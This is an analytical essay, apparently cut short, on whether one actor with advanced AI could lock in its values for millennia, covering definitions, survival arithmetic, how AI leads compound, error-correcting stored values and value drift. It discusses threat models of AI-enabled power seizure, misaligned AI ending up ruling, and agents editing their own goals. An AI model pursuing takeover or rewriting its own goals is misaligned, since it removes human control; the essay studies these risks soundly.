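# Value lock-in by a single actor with powerful AI: could values stay fixed for millennia?

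## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of those in power are very likely to stay within a much narrower range than was possible before. Several philosophers and researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one. The strongest version of the claim is that a single government, company or person controlling the technology at the right moment could settle which values govern the world for thousands or even millions of years. Sceptics reply that no ruler's intentions have lasted anywhere near that long, and that minds, organisations and software all change.

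*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research group Forethought, describes how this could happen. In his scenario, one country, company or alliance comes out of the development of advanced AI with unmatched military power. It writes a constitution, which can be as intricate as it likes, and trains an AI system to understand the text and aim to enforce it. It then builds its army and police out of AI systems and robots that obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the first system, and watch for anyone trying to build armed machines that wouldn't obey it. Copies of the first system are kept in many places so that no single accident destroys them all. The enforcing systems will change as they learn, so the dominant power occasionally reloads the original system to check whether they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares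 this to a Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of the American framers. He thinks that with these measures the constitution could operate indefinitely.

The AI in this story is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define in *AGI and Lock-in* as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not assume abilities far beyond human level. They also do not expect lock-in to become possible as soon as AGI arrives, because AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to build. They call the power in MacAskill's story a dominant institution, meaning a state, company, coalition or AI-run body that has uncontested military and economic superiority over everyone else, at least for a time.

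*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines an older term, the singleton, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforces itself everywhere. But Bostrom also says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence, internal or external. Starting from a singleton therefore assumes much of what is in dispute. A dominant institution is the better starting point because it can be superior today and lose that superiority in forty years.

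The idea is a little over twenty years old. Bostrom described the singleton in informal remarks in 2002, and later added in a note that one might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. The economist Bryan Caplan came to a similar worry by studying the history of dictatorship. In draft text on Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian states had been short-lived because of something inherent in them or by accident, and he named succession as the key to their longevity. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), in a volume on global catastrophic risks, estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more, and he repeated the estimate in a post on Econlib (2008). Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) made lock-in central to its account of existential catastrophe,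 in which humanity loses its potential by getting locked into a bad set of futures through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. The physicist Jess Riedel then reviewed the case for AI-driven lock-in in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compared society with molten glass, which takes new shapes until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, lists among the book's contentious claims that history runs from early plasticity to later rigidity. The economist Robin Hanson responded to the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman published their work in October 2022. MacAskill returned to the subject with Fin Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and then alone in the essay with the AI-enforced constitution.

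### Three definitions of lock-in

These writers define lock-in differently. For Ord, whom MacAskill quotes in a note, it means that key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The definition in the EA Forum entry *Value lock-in* is stricter, requiring that nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in in terms of uncertainty rather than impossibility. It happens at a given time if two conditions hold. Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. These probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course,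 while still having to treat the weather as chance. They avoid Ord's version because it depends on who has the option to make a change, which is often hard to say. For example, it is unclear whether an AI official built never to want to disobey has the option of disobeying. The uncertainty definition can be applied without settling that question.

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of but does not rely on it, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are vague. He instead treats lock-in as a high degree of what he calls persistent path-dependence. An event has this property if history could easily have gone otherwise, if its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if those effects change the expected value of the far future. He also considers defining lock-in as a state that society enters and then very probably stays in. A loose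 definition of that state would include a pleasant, free society that lasts for thousands of years, while a tight one would exclude a society stuck for ever in a cycle of boom and bust, and both results seem wrong.

The definitions disagree about a ruler who could change course but never does. Suppose he does not age, commands an obedient army of AI systems, and can rewrite any law, including the founding ones, by signing an order. He is content, hears only the arguments he chooses to hear, and never signs. Read literally, Ord's wording implies that this society is not locked in, because the ruler could still change its laws. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, it is locked in if a well-informed observer would put the chance of him ever signing near zero. MacAskill thinks rulers like this, who could change their views but won't, are among the central cases the word should cover.

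If who won at the start still matters centuries later, that is enough for persistent path-dependence, even if the social order has changed a good deal. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligence that does what its makers intend. Government might change dramatically in either case, and the far future might still be better or worse depending on which country won. Whether this is also lock-in, as Finnveden et al. define it, depends on how far the range of likely values has shrunk, and "almost impossible to change" hardly describes it.

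The uncertainty definition seems the most useful for asking whether values would stay fixed, because it concerns what will happen rather than what someone has the formal power to do. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, it does not distinguish a dictator's rash decree from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind. They also require values to stay fixed for millions of years, so ten thousand years under one creed would not qualify, even though that is about twice as long as recorded history.

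### What exactly would last

A person, a regime, a rule and a set of values can each outlive the others. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s with the means to upload his mind, or to train an AGI that closely imitated him, and then to fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The upload would be a whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical software copy of a particular human mind. It would preserve the person but not necessarily his values, since people sometimes change their minds.

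A regime can survive while its values change. China's Communist Party stayed in power after Mao Zedong died, but Caplan recounts in the Econlib text that Deng Xiaoping allowed people to resume relatively normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. The wording of a rule, such as a permanent ban on some class of weapon, may also survive while each generation of judges reads it differently. MacAskill's scheme therefore includes a step that brings back the original interpreter.

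Values can also persist without any particular person. A ruler who chose to die could still design successors with the same preferences. For this reason, MacAskill focuses on values, including those that specify how they should be revised. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also describe selectively stable institutions, which resist every source of change except a few that their founders endorse, such as democratic votes. Records of how long states last are about regimes, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

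### Feasible, likely, and four questions

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be feasible, and it makes three claims about a world with AGI. The first is that very detailed specifications of values could be preserved without losing any information. The second is that, with enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that pursue those values faithfully until something outside stops them. The third is that such an institution could continue for millions of years or more, provided that most of the world's economic and military powers joined in founding it and gave it the means to defend itself. The paper expresses less confidence in the institution's faithfulness than in the storage of values or the institution's defence, because it has no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

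Whether anyone would lock in their values is a separate question from whether they could, and "AGI and Lock-in" says little about it. The paper allows that almost no humans might want an institution whose goal they could not later change. It also allows that most people, given long enough to think, might reach similar ideas of what is good, in which case it would matter much less who had been in charge. Its claim about millions of years starts from an agreement among most of the world's powers. The claim about a single actor also requires that one party can get into that position without the others' consent. Whether that claim is true depends on four questions.

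1. Can one actor gain control? Without a world hegemon, MacAskill still sees room for narrower kinds of lock-in: inside one country, through a treaty that AI systems enforce, or under defence dominance, where holding territory is much cheaper than taking it. These would fix somebody's values somewhere. Only a dominant institution could fix one actor's values everywhere.

2. Would it want permanence? Some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence over the future. That is weaker than wanting to bind oneself, and a ruler who enjoys power may prefer to keep every option open.

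3. Would its agents stay faithful? Human supporters waver, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters. That presupposes alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues the goals its designers or owners intend, and it presupposes the absence of value drift, an unintended change in those goals over time. Digital error correction can protect a stored file, but a system that goes on learning may change in other ways. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not expect ordinary human politics to resume. They expect that misaligned AI could end up ruling, so the ruler's values would lose without the future becoming open again.

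4. Could it keep power? Invasion, revolt, natural disaster and new technology have all brought down states. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks that technology could remove most of the usual sources of change, including ageing, generational turnover and a government's limited ability to see what is going on. Competition between societies is the one he thinks it is least likely to remove.

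### The arithmetic of lasting

The ruler has to gain control only once, but faithfulness and power have to hold in every year afterwards. The wish for permanence also has to hold for as long as the ruler can revoke it. The usual measure of such a risk is the hazard rate, the chance that something will end in the next year, given that it has survived so far. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

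| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting *T* years, a regime's chance of ending each year has to be about 0.69 divided by *T*. That is 0.07% for a thousand years, 0.007% for ten thousand, and 0.00007% for the million-year scale of *AGI and Lock-in*. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year would look solid to anyone living under it, but it would have only an even chance of lasting 69 years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand.

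When annual risks are small and independent, the total risk is roughly their sum. Suppose values can fail because the AI systems drift, the ruler loses power or the ruler has a change of mind. If these three risks are equal, each must be about 0.023% a year for the values to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. Even if the AI systems never drift and the ruler can't lose power, a 0.5% annual chance that the ruler has a change of mind puts the chance of reaching year 1,000 below 1%.

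The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. MacAskill expects the rate to fall through what he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. Ten such terms add up to 10,230 years, and rulers with a 93% chance of getting through each term would have a roughly even chance of getting through all ten. This requires the yearly hazard to halve with every term, from about 0.7% in the first decade to little more than 0.001% in the last term. The rate could also rise, if organisations function less well and become less able to adapt as they age.

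The same formula, applied in the other direction, gives the main argument that lock-in is likely and not just feasible. Suppose an open society has a fixed chance each year of falling into a permanently stable state. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability that the society has avoided such a state is 37% after a thousand years and under 1% after five thousand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this as a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilise some of its features. Karnofsky argues similarly that a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, whereas a few years in favour could be enough to bring lock-in about. The argument depends on such states existing and on the yearly chance staying above zero. A society might push that chance close to zero by guarding against lock-in, although Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would count that as a minimal form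 of stabilisation. The argument also doesn't settle whose values would win, since a broad coalition that permanently bans a weapon would satisfy it as well as a dictator would.

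## Theory: why the arrival of AGI might be decisive, and whether one actor could win

The chance that a society falls into a permanent state need not be the same every year. MacAskill and several others think that much of it falls in the years around the arrival of AGI. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Society's values can still go in many different directions.
2. AGI will compress many decades of technological change into a few years.
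3. During those years a small lead can grow until the leader is able to overpower everyone else.
4. The winner can then use the new technology to prevent further change.

If all four are true, whoever is ahead during a few particular years could decide which values govern the world for a very long time. The claim about a single actor depends most on the third, because without it no single party would decide for everyone.

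### Early plasticity, later rigidity

MacAskill bases his image of society as molten glass on Chinese history, in a passage the philosopher Eric Schliesser quotes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. During China's Hundred Schools of Thought, which ended in the third century BC, rival philosophies competed and Chinese culture could have taken any of several shapes. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, the glass had set, and ideological change was much harder, though still possible. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in something like the earlier period, because many moral outlooks compete and none has won.

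In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill gives reasons to expect society to become harder to change. Past upheaval is weak evidence that upheaval will continue forever, just as a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. Like Karnofsky, MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of the usual sources of change. He adds that disruptive inventions would run out at technological maturity, a hypothetical point at which people have already made every important discovery.

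Schliesser objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of plasticity. Elsewhere in the book, MacAskill describes the modern world as homogeneous, with a single global culture, which suggests that its values may already be fairly rigid. Schliesser also points out that historians call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period. Intellectual variety and constant war went together in a divided political system, as they did in Machiavelli's Italy. He infers that the absence of empire helps varied values survive, and that anyone who wants to keep society plastic should study the institutions that prevent empire. MacAskill instead treats technology as the main cause of rigidity, even though writing, which he uses as a precedent for AI, greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation.

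The missing measure is a real gap if early plasticity and later rigidity is meant as a general law of history. The argument about AGI can make do with less. It needs a few powers with different values, any of which might come out ahead, and the United States and China are enough for that. Schliesser's point about empire seems more important, and it partly supports MacAskill. The Warring States period ended when one state, Qin, conquered the others, so the example suggests that plasticity ends when somebody wins. (Qin's own dynasty then fell within about fifteen years.)

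Schliesser's last objection is that the argument assumes world peace, because *AGI and Lock-in* starts from an agreement among most of the great powers. This is a fair criticism of the coalition version, but it doesn't apply if one party wins without the others' agreement.

### Could anyone tell that they live at a turning point?

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the hinge of history, and the debate over whether any generation could know this about its own time now goes by that name. MacAskill argued the sceptical side before he wrote *What We Owe the Future*. Suppose civilisation lasts for 10,000 centuries and one of them has more influence over the future than any other. Somebody who knew nothing else would give the present century a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that one. To raise the chance to even odds, they would need evidence about 10,000 times likelier to turn up in the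 pivotal century than in an ordinary one. Arguments that persuade people at the time are rarely that strong, since clever people have found such arguments persuasive before. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), give the example of Karl Marx, who also lived at the start of a radical economic change. He identified real trends, such as the accumulation of capital and downward pressure on wages, but wrongly predicted that they would end in a crisis.

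There are two good replies to the doubt that this century is the hinge of history. First, the centuries should not start with equal odds of being the most influential. A permanent lock-in can happen only once and would leave later centuries little to decide, so early centuries are more likely to be the influential ones. Second, the argument doesn't require this to be the most influential century. It requires AGI to arrive and make lock-in feasible, which people can judge on technical evidence. The doubt is a reason to be less confident in the whole argument, but it doesn't identify a false premise.

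Some of the decisive choices may have come long before AGI. MacAskill thinks it possible that the American founders have already steered the far future. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas in its constitution, the founders will have made some of those choices in Philadelphia in 1787, though they could not have known it.

### A century of progress in a decade

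In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for the second premise by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year. They estimated in 2025 that potential AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of given ability was falling roughly tenfold a year while the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little research. Once AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers, total effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

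Making progress ten times faster takes far more than ten times as many researchers, because the easiest discoveries come first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use economists' estimates of both effects to calculate that achieving a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, close to doubling every year. In their cautious scenario, where training runs have stopped growing, effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

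That apparently enormous margin depends partly on how much thinking can achieve without experiments, since drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is closer to a guess than a calculation. In a footnote they try a less favourable model, in which progress speeds up by only a fixed amount each time the number of researchers is multiplied by the same factor. The ten-million-fold increase then gives only slightly more than the tenfold speed-up, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". A large acceleration therefore seems plausible if AI can replace human researchers, but a full century of progress in a decade is less certain than it appears from the headline numbers.

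The software feedback loop is the part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's account that matters most for who wins. AI systems improve the programs and training methods behind AI, and the better systems then make further improvements, all without new chips. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. If it yields less, the burst of progress dies away. They put the odds of sustained acceleration at roughly even.

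Legislatures, courts and foreign ministries would not keep pace with AI-driven technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Rival governments that might have had several years to stop the leading AI actor would have only months.

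### How a lead of a few months grows

Take two rivals, A and B, that develop AI along exactly the same path, with B three months behind. Suppose first that growth is steady and capability doubles every 12 months. A is then about 19% ahead of B, and is still 19% ahead fifty years later, because three months of growth always raises capability by the same percentage.

Now suppose that growth accelerates, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. B is still three months behind, but A's advantage grows because A completes more doublings in three months than it used to. The advantage is 2 to the power of the number of doublings A completed in the last three months.

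| Time A currently takes to double | A's advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point with a formula. Let output at time *t* be *e* to the power *t*², and let the leader be one unit of time ahead. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is then *e* to the power (2*t* + 1), which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, *e* to the power *t*, the ratio stays at about 2.7.

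Many people conclude from this that once AI research is fully automated, any gap will grow ever faster and even a small lead will become impossible to overcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call fully autonomous AI research an intelligence recursion. They think it will tempt states that want to overtake their rivals, despite the danger of losing control of the process. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others even if nobody concentrates power in a very small group.

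But growth can't accelerate forever. When A reaches the limits of technology, B gets there three months later and the ratio falls back to one. A's superiority is therefore enormous for only about as long as its original lead. To make it last, A has to use that time either to stop B or to take something that B can't get later.

It is also unclear how large an advantage would be decisive. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give this advantage over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals only slightly behind. Military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a leader would also have to overcome its opponents' nuclear deterrent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as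 the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might not gain a decisive military advantage.

Hanson makes a broader criticism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill's book gives great weight to the potential immortality of AI systems, but Hanson replies that immortality doesn't produce a takeover, since one can easily imagine immortals competing in a decentralised world. The only scenario he finds even remotely adequate is Bostrom's, in which one AI system quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts even that one. He seems right that premise 3 depends on speed, because if capability never doubles faster than once a year, a three-month lead isn't enough for anyone to take over the world.

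### A state, a company or a faction

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how one country could become dominant without attacking others. The post assumes that once AI and robots can do all work, output can buy more labour, which raises output again. In its growth model, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose a bloc starts with 60% of world output and stops trading with the rest of the world. After the bloc's output has doubled four times, its share is 90%. After eight doublings, its share is more than 99%, while the rest of the world's output has only about tripled.

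A country that starts with less than half of world output cannot do this alone. The United States has about a quarter, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, but a country that expected to double its output every few months might accept the cost.

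The post treats technological diffusion as the most serious objection, because everyone else can copy what the leader has to discover. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, and the new robots would end up there too. The post tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to prevent copying, and leaves open whether any country would make one. Copying might become harder once AI systems do most of the research, because fewer people would know the secrets, but that would help the leader only if it also stopped selling the results.

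A company would find it easier to coordinate such an effort but would start much further behind. The post describes a hypothetical firm with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines. The firm would have to double this capital every month to overtake, within nine months, the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. The author estimated that each doubling would take about a year just after AGI, but in a later note judged faster growth more plausible if the AI had first gone through a rapid round of self-improvement. The firm's own government would also have strong national security reasons to intervene. The post describes a company overtaking everyone else as plausible but unlikely.

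The remaining route is for a small group to seize a state that is already ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this possibility and cite work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help a small group seize power. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, the group would need far fewer willing supporters.

These routes do not all lead to a single set of values. A bloc of democracies that outgrew its rivals would still contain many parties and governments. Its members would also have to worry about being left behind in turn. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. The Forethought post suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this. A group that had seized the leading state would have the central control needed to block copying and no partners to satisfy. The economic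 route and the seizure of a state are therefore most dangerous in combination, and lock-in by a strictly single actor probably requires something like both.

### How close the race is now

Governments already act as if a lead in AI will last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the durable lead assumption and finds it in an American executive order that promises to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The data on current models are mixed on whether leads last.

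Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These are changes between models, and some leave the same company in front. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for instance, OpenAI's o3-pro replaced its o3.

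Followers are not far behind either. In an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the estimated lag depends somewhat on whether it is measured in months or in points. On a separate test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

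The lead has changed often since 2023, but only among American developers. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the index in that time has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. If the contest that matters is between states, the United States has led throughout this period.

This evidence doesn't show what would happen after AI automates AI research. One would expect a close race while growth is fairly steady and companies sell or publish what they make. A seven-month lead is a 1.5-fold advantage if capability doubles every year, but a 128-fold advantage if it doubles every month. (Index points are not units of output, so this only illustrates the mechanism.) A close race could even make the start of automation more important, since the winner would be whoever happened to be ahead that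 month. The index also compares only models that outsiders can test. A developer that had automated its own research might keep its best system private, and the published gap would then understate the real one.

The data count against one simple scenario, in which a developer pulls ahead well before automation and everyone can see who will win. Any decisive lead would have to come from the acceleration.

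### Trade, substitutes and plural AI

Goldstein and Salib argue that first-mover advantages usually fade, in response to the worry that whoever first claims the resources of space will keep them for ever. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best. An owner who holds out for a better price gives other people a reason to invent substitutes, and owning a resource doesn't give anyone a monopoly on new ways to use it. When these pressures are too weak, a democratic government can break up a dominant company, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

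This is a strong argument about companies in a functioning market, and it makes lasting dominance by a company look less likely. It is much weaker when applied to a state. Antitrust law works because a government has authority over the firm, but no government has authority over a dominant institution. Trade moves resources only if the owner agrees to sell, and a ruler who wants control more than wealth may refuse. Substitutes also take time. Standard Oil was founded in 1870, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up about forty years later, in 1911, whereas a lead in AI might become overwhelming within one or two years.

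Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argues for spreading AI capabilities widely in the interview *Plural AI* (Naam 2026). He says that competition among several developers of closed models carries much less risk than a single laboratory and makes monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models add to this effect. He classes AI with the printing press and the internet, and thinks that broad access helps defenders protect their systems. He would also like developers to use their AI systems to check one another's. The interview gives further reasons to doubt that one firm will win, including that users can easily switch between language models and that these models lack the network effects that protect operating systems.

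The 17 changes of lead and the four-month lag fit this account well. But Naam is partly recommending a policy, and plural AI has to survive the period when a leader has the most to gain by ending it. Open models lag by only four months because developers keep releasing them and followers can learn from what the leaders sell. A government that took control of the leading developers could stop both. Competition would then have to come from rivals that already had their own chips, energy and research staff. At present that mainly means China, which is seven months behind on Epoch's average.

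## Theory: can AI store values and stay faithful to them?

If one actor wins and its police, soldiers and officials are AI systems, its values will last only as long as those systems keep acting on them. *AGI and Lock-in* divides the problem into four steps: the actor has to record its values in enough detail to settle unforeseen cases, protect the record from damage, build agents that act on it, and keep those agents from changing as they learn. Most of the disagreement is about the last two steps.

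### A record that can answer questions

Texts are a poor way to store values because they leave so much out. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technologies, because they didn't write down enough of their views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing values in a mind instead, so that later generations can ask it questions. This could be a whole-brain emulation of a founder, if the technology exists, or a newly designed AI. Before taking up its role, the new AI would spend a long time discussing borderline cases with the founders and learning what each rule was for. It would also keep a large store of data about the founders, which it could use to predict what they would have said about cases they never discussed. Such a mind might preserve a requirement to make decisions democratically, reverence for a particular religion,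 or an instruction always to do what some group of people would have wanted.

An emulation of the ruler would be the most detailed record of his values, but it would be poorly suited to serving as an official. Human goals are partly about oneself, so a thousand copies of a dictator who wants to rule would each want to rule, and they could end up in conflict. Human minds also change with age, hunger and social pressure, which would serve no purpose in this role. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that engineers might remove these faults from an emulation, or that strict institutions might control them. But they expect newly designed AI to arrive sooner and to give its makers more control.

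An AI that only imitates the founder need not share his wish to be in charge personally. But it may have misunderstood him, for example by learning from his insincere speeches. That mistake would happen once, whereas a dynasty risks a new one at every succession. Suppose each succession has a 5% chance of losing the founder's values. With a succession every 25 years, the values have only a 13% chance of lasting a thousand years. If an AI has a 20% chance of having misunderstood the founder at the start and never changes afterwards, they have an 80% chance. The AI's advantage is so large because this example assumes its values never drift.

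### Copies, votes and shared faults

Protecting the record is the easiest step. Suppose the institution keeps several copies of the stored mind in different places, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of silent corruption. Every year the institution compares the copies and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. In the worst case, where all corrupted copies agree, the record is lost if more than half of the copies are corrupted in the same year. With three copies, the annual chance of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

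Now add a fault that hits every copy at once, such as a bad software update, with a chance of 0.0001 (0.01%) per year.

| Copies | Chance of loss per year, independent faults only | Over 1,000 years | Over 1,000 years, with the shared fault added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.0000012% | 0.001% | 9.5% |

Going from three copies to nine almost eliminates the independent risk. The shared fault still leaves a 9.5% chance of loss over a thousand years, which even a thousand copies would not reduce. To get that chance below 1%, the institution would have to make the shared fault ten times rarer. Correlated failure is therefore the main risk for anyone trying to preserve something for millennia.

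Visible damage is easier to deal with than silent corruption. If an earthquake destroys a data centre, it is clear which copy is gone, and any surviving copy can replace it. If three copies each have a 1% chance of being visibly destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million.

The same method works inside each computer. Suppose the stored mind takes up a petabyte, which is eight million billion bits, and each bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. If the computer stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote each day, it will make several hundred thousand errors over a billion years. If it stores every bit five times, the chance of even one error in that time is about 0.003%. More efficient error-correcting codes need less extra storage.

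Errors can corrupt calculations as well as stored data. The simplest way to protect a computation is to split it into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a computation with 10³⁰ operations needs only about twice as much duplication as one with 10¹⁵.

*AGI and Lock-in* states two assumptions behind these results. The data must consist of discrete numbers, as in almost all current AI systems, and the errors must be independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer affects all its bits together. Keeping copies around the world protects against this, leaving only global catastrophes and deliberate action as threats. The reasoning seems sound for hardware, but it is much less clear whether it applies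 to errors of judgement.

### How a perfect copy can still drift

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program as written, but if the program learns, running it correctly also changes it. For example, an AI inspector built to find banned weapons might learn over twenty years that people who hide weapons usually encrypt their messages, and so start looking for encryption. Later it might begin to treat encryption as an offence in itself, which is a rule that nobody wrote. Error correction would not prevent this, because no bit has flipped, and each change would have looked like useful learning.

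This couldn't happen if the inspector's goal sat in a separate file that learning never changed. But an agent able to edit its own software could still change the file, and whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines three types of agent. A hedonistic agent judges a future by whatever goal it will have at that time. An ignorant agent judges by its present goal but doesn't foresee that its actions might change that goal. A realistic agent also judges by its present goal but foresees such changes.

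Each of these agents could make an edit to itself that would leave it perfectly satisfied with any outcome. The hedonistic agent makes the edit, because its future self will rate every outcome as perfect. The ignorant agent has no reason to seek the edit but might make it by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would stop looking for weapons afterwards, counts that as a loss, and decides against it. A ruler would want realistic agents, but this protects them only against changes they can foresee, and it depends on their having an explicit goal.

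Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe human values as spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, so a new experience can change what people want as well as what they know. Humans evolved this way partly because our ancestors benefited from goals that changed with hunger, age and social surroundings. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could leave out many of these causes of change. But they might not be able to leave out learning, since an agent that learned nothing would soon be useless in a changing world.

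### Goals stated in changing concepts

Learning can also undermine an agent's goal by changing the concepts used to define it. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being an agent's model of what exists. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in the model at all, so the goal may no longer refer to anything in the model.

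De Blanc proposes translating the goal. The agent looks for a mapping from states in the new model to states in the old one, chosen so that each model can predict the other's predictions as accurately as possible. It then values each new state according to the old states that correspond to it.

De Blanc tested this on a very small problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best mapping from ten runs of his program matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The translated goal gives full value to the right end and none to the other positions, which is what most people would expect.

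The example works well partly because the goal was at an end of the corridor, where the agent can recognise it. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third of the four positions. The same mapping would give full value to the fourth of the five positions and about half to the middle one. That is a reasonable answer, but someone who thought of the third position as "just right of centre" might call it correct, while someone who thought of it as "third from the left" would not. The original goal didn't distinguish between these descriptions because they referred to the same place in the old corridor. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would require too much computation for large models.

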